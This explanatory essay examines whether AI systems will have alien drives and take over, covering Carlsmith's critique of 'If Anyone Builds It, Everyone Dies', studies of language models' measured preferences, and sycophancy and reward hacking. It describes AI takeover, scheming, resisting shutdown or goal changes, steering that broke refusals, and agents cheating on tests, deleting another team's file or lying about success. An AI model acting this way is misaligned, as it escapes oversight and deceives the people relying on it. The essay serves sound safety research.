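Carlsmith reconstructs the central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* roughly as follows:

1. AIs made with anything like current methods will have a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to rewarded behaviour in training.
2. What these AIs want most is a world that people would find almost worthless.
3. Superintelligent AIs of this kind will be able to take over the world and get what they want most.
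4. So if we build superintelligent AIs with these methods, they will take over and create an almost worthless world.

He finds the first step plausible but isn't sure of it. Natural selection couldn't give early humans a motive to pursue genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas language models learn concepts like honesty early in training. He also thinks some pessimists count only the failures as evidence. Anyone who worried more when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved bizarrely should have worried less when most later assistants didn't. Still, he suspects that current models' motives would look quite alien if we understood how they make decisions.

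Carlsmith uses "human-like motives" to mean motives built from human concepts. An AI that wanted to make paperclips, as we understand paperclips, would therefore have human-like motives in his sense, even though hardly any humans share that goal. He is asking about AIs whose motives don't quite match any concept we have.

He grants the second step for AIs with long-term goals for the world, at least for the sake of argument. He sees it as a new version of the older claim that human values are fragile.

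Carlsmith mainly disagrees that an AI that wants the world to be different would therefore try to take over. The book argues that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI a reason to take over, but that other reasons may outweigh it. Most people would like an extra million dollars, but few rob banks, because they can live well enough without the money, think robbery is wrong and don't want to go to prison. Similarly, an AI could be content with what it can get legitimately, object to the steps a takeover would require, or fear the consequences of failing.

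These reasons would matter much less if taking over were easy. The AI would have little fear of failure, and with enough routes to power it could probably find one that involved nothing it objected to. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that takeover would be this easy. He is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, whose opportunities developers can still restrict, and he wants to use those AIs to help make later ones safe.

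An AI with perfect values could also have a reason to take over, since it could do more good with more power. So making an AI's long-term goals less alien wouldn't by itself make it accept human control.

### Caring about outcomes and refusing actions

Suppose telling one lie today would save you from telling five next week. You would tell it if you wanted to lie as little as possible, but not if you simply refused to lie, even though refusing would lead you to lie more. Philosophers call the first motive consequentialist, because it concerns outcomes, and the second deontological, because it concerns actions.

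Carlsmith thinks an AI should ask only whether its next action follows its instructions, rather than try to follow as many instructions as possible. An AI that wanted to follow as many as possible would have a reason to resist shutdown, because it could follow more if it kept running. An AI that considered only its next action would let people switch it off, even though it would never follow another instruction.

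Companies will also want AIs that can work toward distant results, such as making money over the next ten years. Carlsmith thinks an AI could do this simply because someone told it to, without valuing the money for its own sake. He compares it to a person who works hard to save children's lives because that is what a virtuous person would do. But the AI would still have a reason to gain power during the task, since power helps make money. Its instructions would have to rule out breaking the law and resisting shutdown, and the AI would have to care enough about those restrictions.

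Yudkowsky has argued that powerful AIs will act as if they were maximizing a single consistent utility function, because agents that don't can lose out by their own standards. For example, someone might pay a little for each of several swaps and end up with what they had at the start. An agent that refuses to lie today, even though this leads it to lie five times next week, might seem inconsistent. Carlsmith answers that it can still rank its options consistently at each moment, even if each day it cares about not lying that day. He also doubts that such inconsistency would hurt an agent enough to matter, since someone who wants to succeed in life will usually gain more from a public speaking class than from making all their preferences consistent.

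### Why refusing actions might tolerate more error

Carlsmith imagines two AIs that are identical except that one is motivated by honesty and the other by "schmonesty". The two concepts lead to the same behaviour throughout training but differ in some unusual cases. If honesty keeps the first AI from going rogue, schmonesty may also restrain the second, provided the concepts also agree in the cases where going rogue is possible. People's concepts of honesty differ as well. Two friends might disagree about whether it is dishonest to let someone keep a flattering false belief, but you could still trust both with your money.

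Carlsmith also compares picking out photographs that contain a cat with creating the most catlike image possible. A slightly wrong concept of a cat will do little harm in the first task but could do a lot in the second. A similar problem arises when someone searches for the image that a face detector scores highest. He thinks refusing to go rogue is more like sorting photographs. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action in the world.

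Even an AI that looked for the most "schmonest" action might only do something odd. Power is useful for almost any long-term goal, but an AI doesn't usually need to control the world to make its next statement more honest. Carlsmith therefore considers an AI with alien motives safe enough if it follows instructions whenever it has a real chance to go rogue, or if its failures in those situations are harmless, such as producing useless work.

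He points out that although researchers have argued that human values are fragile, nobody has made a comparable case about corrigibility. Such an argument would have to show that a small change in an AI's reasons for refusing to go rogue would probably lead it to seek power, even if its behaviour in training stayed the same. This is a fair challenge to the book's argument, but the lack of such an argument doesn't show that corrigibility is robust.

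### The comparison with image classifiers

People can alter a picture of a gorilla so that an image classifier labels it a school bus, while any human still sees a gorilla. These networks evidently don't recognize things quite as humans do, yet they can be reliable enough to use, even on pictures unlike those they were trained on. Carlsmith suggests that choosing actions that fit a common-sense reading of some instructions may be a similar task, one that an AI could do in an alien way and still nearly always get right.

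He says that he is no expert on the evidence about classifiers, and that AIs that might destroy the world must meet a radically higher standard. For example, suppose AIs get a million chances to do something irreversible, with a one-in-a-million probability of taking each one. That error rate would be excellent for a photo-labelling app. But if the chances are independent, the probability of at least one disaster is about 63%. Reducing that to 1% would require an error rate of about one in 100 million.

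The errors might not be independent, since copies of the same model have the same motives and could all fail in the same kind of situation. Carlsmith hopes that if a few copies went rogue, people could use the others to help deal with them. That would work only if most copies kept behaving safely and people had time to respond to the first failure.

An AI with a difficult task also searches through possible plans, whereas a photograph doesn't search for the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the AI's prohibitions catch 9,999 of every 10,000 harmful plans. If it considers 100,000 harmful plans, about ten will get through, and if those are the most effective plans, it will probably choose one of them. The AI is trying to make as much money as possible within limits set by its concept of honesty, not to be as honest as possible, so errors in that concept matter a great deal.

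Carlsmith accepts this in a footnote. He hopes that a general motive to follow instructions would do less harm if it failed than a separate rule against lying would, because an AI that misunderstood its instructions might pursue the task less effectively. This is plausible if the misunderstanding affects everything the AI does, but an AI could understand "make money" perfectly and misunderstand only the limits on how to make it.

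Developers can also test a classifier on new photographs and count its mistakes, but they can't safely give an AI a real chance to take over the world to see what it does. Carlsmith suggests two ways to reduce the difference between testing and use. Developers could avoid making an AI more capable when they give it dangerous opportunities, so that they test it at the level of ability it will have in use. They could also keep checking and training it on a random sample of its real work. If the AI couldn't tell which tasks they would check, it couldn't distinguish the dangerous ones from training.

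### Problems that Carlsmith concedes

Plans that the prohibitions don't rule out are examples of what researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy. If developers make an AI unwilling to lie, it may find a way to gain power without lying, and if they block that too, it may find another. Carlsmith calls this perhaps the most central worry about relying on prohibitions. He adds that the worry applies equally to an AI with ideal human virtues, if that AI has long-term goals and enough routes to power.

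Absolute prohibitions would cause other problems. An AI that must never lie might become obsessed with the tiny probability that something it says is false, and be useless for anything else. But if its aversion to lying has limited weight, a large enough gain could outweigh it. An AI that refuses to lie might also build another AI that lies on its behalf, unless its motives rule that out too.

Steven Byrnes describes a slower failure in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He imagines an AI that wants there to be as much pleasure as possible and also wants to respect social norms. It might never break a norm but still gradually shift the norms until people accepted a world they would reject today. He worries that the desire for an outcome would eventually outweigh the other motives because they are "squishy", though he allows that it might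 turn out fine. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) also questions how closely safe behaviour is connected with following moral rules.

The comparison with image classifiers fails completely if the AI is a schemer that only pretends to behave well, because classifiers don't label images correctly in order to win our trust. Carlsmith is very worried about this possibility. When he wrote the essay, he knew of no AI that had reasoned that it should scheme to take over because its favourite world would be worthless to humans. The misbehaviour he had seen mostly served recognizable aims, such as finishing a task or surviving. He takes some comfort from this but says it could change fast.

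Alien motives also make an AI harder to predict, even if it isn't faking. We have a good idea of what an honest person would do in an unfamiliar situation, but we would have to run experiments to find out what a "schmonest" AI would do.

### Replies from the pessimists

In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, a page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the hope that AIs will be strange only in rare, extreme cases. They argue that almost every choice a superintelligence makes will be an extreme case because it will have options that no human or AI has had before, just as nearly all the food in a modern supermarket would have been extreme for our distant ancestors. Carlsmith thinks this could happen, but that developers could avoid it by increasing AIs' abilities and opportunities gradually and continuing to train them on the work they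 actually do.

Jeremy Gillen doubts that gradual testing can do this much. His essay *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* bears on the same hope, though it isn't a reply to Carlsmith. He imagines engineers who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake. They will soon fix the leaks and the drag, but the ship also has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They can succeed if their theory of waves and materials is good enough to calculate what they can't test on the lake. Gillen thinks AI researchers have no such theory. If they train the AI on each fault they notice, it may only learn to pass the test, and they would then lose the evidence that anything was wrong.

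Developers would also need the AI to let them keep correcting it. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a smart AI would not, by default, let developers change its goals once it could prevent this. They argue that you could lose a dislike of spinach without regret, but you would refuse a pill that made you want to kill people, however happy you would be with your new desires.

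One commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought that an AI's good behaviour so far is weak evidence about this danger, because an AI that wanted only reward would behave well while people could control it and might stop behaving well once they couldn't. Another commenter expected prohibitions to be shallower in AIs than in people. People enjoy thinking of themselves as good, so their morals shape what they want, whereas training an AI to get results would make results its main aim and leave the prohibitions superficial. The AI might then see an order to stop as another obstacle to finishing its task.

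This commenter would rather make keeping people in control the AI's main goal. Max Harms proposes something similar in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He would train an AI to want only corrigibility, instead of giving it a goal such as curing cancer and adding corrigibility as a limit. The AI would then have no other goal that conflicts with accepting correction. But the AI would now be optimizing for corrigibility, so by Carlsmith's own comparison with cats, an error in that concept could matter more.

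Carlsmith himself says it "seems extremely dangerous" to rely on AIs to refuse power when they are smarter than us and have strange drives. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work, but shares their alarm that anyone might have to try. He hopes that AIs of intermediate ability can help researchers find a way to make superintelligence without such motives, or to control its motives much more precisely. Another commenter objected that this doesn't deal with the "anyone" in the book's title, because even if one developer kept its AIs safely within limits, another could build one without those limits.

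## What measurements of language models' preferences show

Most of the arguments so far concern AIs that nobody has built. But researchers can already ask language models which outcomes they prefer and check whether the answers are consistent. If training left a model's goals largely to chance, we would expect its answers to be strange and models from different companies to disagree.

The best-known study of this kind, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025), concluded that large models have coherent values that nobody designed, and that some are shocking. Its critics think much of what looked shocking came from how the researchers asked the questions.

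### From pairs of outcomes to a utility function

Mazeika and colleagues listed 500 possible outcomes. Some concern the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others concern the world, such as global poverty falling by 10% or an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They usually asked about each pair ten times, varying the order of the options. They tested 18 open models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o.

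Researchers first checked whether the answers formed a ranking. A model that prefers a kayak to a horse and a horse to ten dollars should prefer the kayak to the ten dollars. If it takes the money, its choices are circular. A model that answered at random would make circular choices for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. In the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

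The researchers then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the answers. They used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as varying a little each time someone asks. It follows a bell curve with an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5. The square root is about 0.71, so the fraction is about 1.41, and Φ(1.41) is about 0.92. The model should choose x about 92% of the time. If both standard deviations were 2, the same gap would give only about 64%.

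To test the fit, the researchers used the utilities to predict answers they had left out of the calculation. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity, and this worked better in larger models.

A consistent ranking is not very strong evidence of values. A program that always chose the option that came first alphabetically would rank its options consistently, but nobody would say it wanted anything. So it matters that Mazeika and colleagues also ran tests that such a program would fail. For example, a coin flip between two outcomes should be worth the average of the two, and larger models came closer to this. Larger models also rated a situation more highly if it was likely to lead to something good. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example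 by making hard work reduce the chance of promotion.

The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many paintings, but the utilities still often failed to predict the models' open-ended answers.

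### The preferences that looked alien

The most widely discussed results concern the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o about different numbers of people from different countries, and used its answers to calculate how many lives in one country it treated as equal to one life in another. It valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued lives in Pakistan above those in China, and lives in China well above those in the United States. Similarly, it valued one atheist about as much as ten Christians.

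GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. Larger models tended to rate futures lower if their strongest preferences would be reversed in them. Bostrom's argument about protecting final goals would predict this. But the models were only rating descriptions, and the researchers say the result doesn't show that current models actively resist having their values changed.

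The ratio of ten to one depends partly on the curve the researchers used. They assumed that the utility of saving N people from a given country is

U(N) = a ln N + b

so that going from one life to ten adds as much as going from ten to a hundred. If two countries have the same a, and their values of b differ by d, the exchange rate between them is e^(d/a). With a = 0.5, a difference of 1.15 gives a rate of about ten to one. With a = 1, the same difference gives a rate of about three to one. A model that pays little attention to the number of lives can therefore seem to put an enormous discount on some of them, even if it only mildly prefers one country to another. These values of a and d are invented, but the same thing could happen with real ones.

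Many of the other results were ordinary. GPT-4o discounted future money along roughly the same kind of curve as people do, and larger models fitted this curve better than smaller ones. Larger models generally chose against outcomes that would give an AI power through physical force, though some capable models were exceptions. The models' political preferences also clustered on the American left.

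Later work has reproduced both the ordinary and the disturbing preferences. In *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, newer models preferred saving more lives over fewer, people over animals, and elephants over cockroaches. But they also valued people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians. So the unequal weights weren't just noise in GPT-4o's answers.

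### What happens when a model can decline to choose

Mazeika and colleagues made the models choose one of the two options every time. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o about the same countries but let it answer that it had no preference. It gave that answer for every pair, so all 11 countries got the same score. When they removed the neutral option, the hierarchy reappeared.

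This doesn't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally. Developers try to stop their models from favouring one nationality over another, and "no preference" is the respectable answer. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model might deny having a preference if asked directly. But we would expect the same results from a model with only a slight leaning that shows up when it has to break a tie. That would be much less alarming than a willingness to sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person.

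Khan and colleagues also gave five models questions from international opinion surveys. Changing only the order of the possible answers, or whether the model replied with a number or with the words, often moved the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the human averages for different countries. In another test, the models rated cover letters from job applicants. Asking for reasons before the rating could change which cultural traits they seemed to favour.

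Mazeika and colleagues had run similar checks and found much more stability. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs, and GPT-4o's utilities for the outcomes hardly changed. The two findings are compatible. A list that includes both a free kayak and an asteroid strike contains many easy comparisons, so the overall ranking could stay much the same even if the answers to close questions changed. The alarming results came from close questions, such as the choice between two nationalities.

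The order of the options causes a related problem. When they had no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. They average the answers over both orders, so a model that always answers "A" counts as evenly split, and this made their predictions considerably more accurate. The correction is sensible, but the improvement doesn't confirm their interpretation, because averaging would also help if the habit were just a bias that hid a weak preference.

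*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. It compared the values each model ranked highest in the abstract with those its choices favoured in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When the models could answer that two values were equal or that it depended, they did so in 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons.

Leaving out these neutral answers made the two rankings agree much more closely. For Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that models have some firm priorities, and that forced answers hide them among many weak ones. But when Mahajan and colleagues also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few definite choices were left. The measured agreement therefore depended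 heavily on which answers the researchers allowed.

### Whether models act on their preferences

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models' preferences affect their work by offering seven models something they had said they wanted. They first measured each model's preferences by the same method as *Utility Engineering*, and the resulting utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the answers held back for testing.

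They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations as entries in a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving people of a certain nationality. For each task, the researchers compared an entry written for an outcome the model rated highly with one written for an outcome it rated poorly. Three other language models, which were not told about the prize, judged which entry was better. The researchers used the same procedure to test other changes to the prompt.

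| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Prize the model rated highly, against one it rated poorly | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| Being called "world-class", against being called "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Prize that would fund something harmful, against no stated prize | 40.5% |

Offering the models a prize they had ranked highly made no detectable difference to their writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The models were able to write better, since an appeal for effort in the prompt improved their writing in 25 of those combinations.

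However, entries for the harmful prizes got worse even after the researchers excluded outright refusals, so the models didn't simply ignore what the prize was for. The researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. An aversion that developers probably intended therefore affected the work, but a leaning toward some nationalities, which presumably nobody intended, did not. If that pattern holds more widely, the strange preferences in *Utility Engineering* are less worrying, though the experiment measured only the quality of writing for an imaginary sponsor.

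Preferences may affect what a model recommends more than how hard it works. Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested for both in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). According to Zhou and Ackerman, the team found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they did their tasks. A bias in donation advice could matter a good deal if millions of people asked models where to donate.

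*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) inferred models' priorities from their medical decisions. The researchers gave several models descriptions of patients, asked how likely a disease was, and separately asked for a diagnosis. If a model considers a missed disease nine times as bad as a false alarm and has to decide one way or the other, it should diagnose the disease whenever it thinks the probability is above 10%. The researchers could therefore work backwards from the diagnoses to estimate how bad each model considered each kind of mistake.

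The models were fairly consistent, but all of them had trouble describing the priorities that best explained their own decisions. They also had trouble adopting different priorities when asked. Direct questions also seem to be an unreliable guide to how models act in economic games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences estimated from such questions to predict what models would do in the last round, when they had no future moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with.

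### Models that have to do the task they choose

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the weakness of hypothetical questions by making 20 models start work on whichever task they picked. They use "preference" to mean only a stable tendency to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model feels anything.

In one experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, even when the tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of text. The difference was larger in more capable models.

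In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear, and they preferred explaining concepts to recommending products. Their strongest preference was for questions the researchers had designed to elicit the kind of text models write when they can write anything. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for leisure, though the result partly shows that models choose to write what they tend to write anyway.

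In a third experiment, which used realistic tasks from different industries, the models tended to favour professional and technical work and to avoid real estate. The researchers think many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that the aims of training don't easily explain them. Developers have good reason to want assistants that will also do routine tasks, such as alphabetizing a list.

These preferences may be unintended, but most are familiar from people. Plenty of people find sorting words dull and dread giving bad news. Human writing is also full of complaints about tedious work, so the models could have picked up the attitude in pretraining. Wang and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no access to the models before post-training. They also didn't give people the same choices, so we don't know how far the models' preferences differ from ours. The dislike of real estate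 is harder to explain, though it may come from another feature those tasks share.

The study supports the finding that more capable models are more consistent. However, several models strongly tended to choose whichever option was listed first, or whichever was listed second. When Wang and colleagues excluded those models, the link between capability and consistency weakened for the questions and was no longer statistically significant for the industry tasks. Weak models may have looked incoherent partly because they kept choosing the option in the same position.

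### Whose preferences the questions measure

All these studies measure the assistant, which is only one of the characters a network can play. Mazeika and colleagues told a Llama model to answer as various American politicians and measured the utilities of each. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with those of Donald Trump. We would expect this if preferences belong largely to the character, as the persona selection model holds.

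*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* examined how a network produces these different preferences. The researchers had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between thousands of pairs of tasks. In each model's internal activity, they found a direction that tracked how much the assistant favoured a task. It predicted preferences for new tasks well, with correlations of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. Instructions also changed how tasks scored along this direction. For example, tasks about cheese scored higher if the prompt said "You adore cheese".

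The researchers changed the probability that Gemma would choose one of two tasks from about 1% to about 99% by strengthening this direction on the words that described that task and weakening it on the words that described the other. Strengthening it throughout the text also made Gemma comply with 65% of a set of harmful requests that it had previously refused.

The researchers then had Gemma play other characters, including an evil one. The evil character's preferences had a slight negative correlation with the assistant's (−0.15), but the direction they had found using only the assistant still predicted the evil character's preferences, with a correlation of 0.24. Gemma seems to reuse part of the same internal representation of favouring a task across characters, while the character determines which tasks are favoured. But a correlation of 0.24 is low, so the representations are far from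 identical.

On the shoggoth view, one hidden agent is behind the assistant and every other character the model plays. If that were true, we might expect some preferences to stay the same whichever character the model played. The researchers found no clear sign of such preferences. This is some evidence against a hidden agent, but it isn't strong, because an agent that played its parts faithfully might not reveal its own preferences when choosing between everyday tasks.

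The results for Qwen were also weaker, and the researchers couldn't control its choices in the same way. When they compared the ordinary assistant with a version trained to be a sadist, the direction found in one was almost useless for predicting the other's preferences. Characters created by a prompt may share more with the assistant than those created by further training.

Further training can also make a model's preferences less consistent. Safety researchers often train models to have a particular fault, such as a secret loyalty, so that they can study it. Apart from that fault, the model should behave like a normal assistant, and some researchers have started checking whether its preferences are consistent as one test of this. In their early tests, almost all the altered models, including some with emergent misalignment, had less decisive preferences than the models they came from, though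 most still did well on a standard test of knowledge.

Not everyone accepts that the altered models are badly damaged, since some were never meant to be normal assistants. But if they are damaged, part of the strange behaviour in those experiments may come from the damage rather than from a new character with firm goals. The result also suggests that the consistency *Utility Engineering* found comes from ordinary training and is fairly easy to disrupt. If a model had a fixed set of goals, we might expect its preferences to survive a little training on something else, or to change to another consistent set.

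Researchers can also change the preferences deliberately. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to answer like a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They take this as evidence that developers could control a model's values directly. The result shows that the model's answers are easy to change, but it doesn't show that anything deeper changed.

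### Chance, human opinion or the method

Models from different companies have partly similar preferences, which there would be no reason to expect if each model's values were a separate random draw. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models became more similar as the models became more capable, and they suggest that this is because the models learn from much of the same text. Wang and colleagues found a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models' preferences for kinds of question, and between 0.5 and 0.6 for work in different industries.

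The agreement isn't complete. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Wang et al., 2026) found that every model tested avoided risk, but to very different degrees. Still, the preferences are far too similar to be independent accidents.

Models could agree with each other and still have alien preferences, because a hidden tendency in training could produce the same odd drive in all of them. The content of their shared preferences is better evidence against alien values. The models favor less poverty and more lives saved, and they choose saving an elephant over saving a cockroach. These are preferences one would expect from training on human writing.

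*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) compares a model with people more directly. Autenrieth asked 23 experts what principles an AI teacher should follow, then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 144 classroom scenarios based on their answers. The model's choices were almost perfectly consistent. They largely matched the experts' views where the experts agreed, and differed mainly where the experts were divided, such as on whether an AI should offer emotional support. A model with alien values could have learned to give answers experts approve of, but then we would have no particular reason to expect it to differ from them mainly where they disagree with each other.

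However, models don't reproduce human opinion faithfully. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that models agree with one another about values much more than people do. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer surveys as people from particular countries would. Even with the better of two kinds of prompt, the models' answers were on average 1.94 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from one another. Models seem to have a narrow and somewhat distorted version of human opinion, and they can't easily answer as someone with different opinions would.

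The unequal value of lives might be one of these distortions. Many people argue that the world neglects the poor, and developers train models not to demean minorities, so the models may have overcorrected and come to favour people from sub-Saharan Africa over Western Europeans. That wouldn't explain why GPT-4o put Japanese lives so far above American ones, and nobody has traced either preference to its source. The results probably look so extreme largely because the method forces a choice and then turns a leaning into an exchange rate. But the leanings can't be only noise from the method, because similar ones appeared in several newer models.

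The results look much more like distorted human opinion than like preferences drawn at random, and the most alarming numbers depend heavily on how researchers obtained them. The measurements are evidence about the preferences that models express, which may differ from their final goals. A model that was hiding its goals would give whatever answers it thought best. Even an honest model can only choose between the options on the list, and people wrote most of the lists. If a model wanted something we have no word for, it could rank kayaks, horses and presidents sensibly without revealing what it wanted.

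Free writing partly avoids the second problem, because the model chooses the subject. Wang and colleagues told each of their 20 models that it had free time and could write about anything. Another model labelled 84% of the 400 essays contemplative, and the most common subjects were memory and attention. When the models also had a computer and web access, their activities were more varied. Some drew mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. These activities are unusual for a coding assistant, but many people would enjoy them. Models have sometimes behaved much more strangely outside such experiments.

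## How far odd behaviour in current systems can be traced to training

Yudkowsky and Soares see odd behaviour in today's models as an early sign of alien drives. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they guess that current AIs are acquiring strange impulses, a bit like the squirrel's urge to hide nuts. Developers can name the reward that caused the behaviour in some of the best-known cases. For others they have only competing theories, and for a few they have no explanation.

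### Flattery

Language models often agree with users who are wrong and praise work that doesn't deserve it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that researchers generally trace this tendency, called sycophancy, to reinforcement learning from human feedback. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so agreement earns more reward. But flattery also appears in models that learn from feedback based on written principles, so human raters may not be the only source.

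One case came close to an experiment. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started flattering users excessively. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later said that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

Flattery is most dangerous when a user is losing touch with reality. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that licence plates contain secret messages for them. They may give an admiring reply a thumbs-up, and nobody will lower that rating a month later, when the person has stopped sleeping. Long conversations can make the problem worse. Ko and Geiping cite research in which models became less and less accurate over several turns as they gave in to the user.

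Yudkowsky and Soares compare this urge to flatter to an animal instinct. In a footnote in their supplement, they mention beavers, which plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that people have silenced. A model may respond similarly to signs that a user wants approval, whether or not approval would help. Such a drive would be crude, but its connection to the reward is clear.

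Sycophancy persists in recent models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen a sycophancy score of 17.0%.

### Cheating on tasks

Models also cheat by scoring well on a task without doing what its designer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a report for MIRI, gives the early example of a simulated boat that drove in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing its race. Today's coding agents sometimes write a program that recognizes the test questions and prints the expected answers.

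Training can quickly make such a trick common. Suppose a model tries a hard programming problem 1,000 times, solving it honestly in 20 attempts and using the trick in 100. Both approaches pass the tests and earn the same reward, so training reinforces the trick five times as often as the honest solution. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers have to design training tasks carefully to prevent this.

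Gray Swan tested how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios and running each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, and didn't report it. The table gives some of the results, including four from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

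| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Rates this far apart, even between models from one company, suggest that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model. The UK AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and in July 2026 it also concluded that cheating depended largely on training techniques, and thought that it didn't imply a human-like intention to deceive. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. Cheating rates ranged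 from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese account of the study, 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026).

Changes to training have also reduced cheating. Before releasing Claude 4, Anthropic closed loopholes in its training tasks, adjusted the reward and made the instructions match it better. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (2025), the report released with the models, gives cheating rates in one training environment of 54% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, 15% for Claude Opus 4 and 13% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models differed in other ways too, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, but the drop is what we would expect if the loopholes had caused the cheating.

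A low rate of cheating in one test doesn't guarantee honesty elsewhere. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that rarely cheated when working alone. After they saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of them cheated. Rogero also cites a study of real coding sessions, in which nearly 2% of the transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases of agents lying about their success or weakening the checks on their work.

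### OpenAI's goblins

Some habits are much harder to connect to anything a developer wanted. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

The first clue was Nerdy, a personality users could select that instructed the model to be playful. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in others.

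OpenAI then compared answers the model had given to the same tasks during training. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The company had applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions grew at nearly the same relative rate when the model wasn't using that personality. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly through a feedback loop, since it also used some of the model's own answers as training examples.

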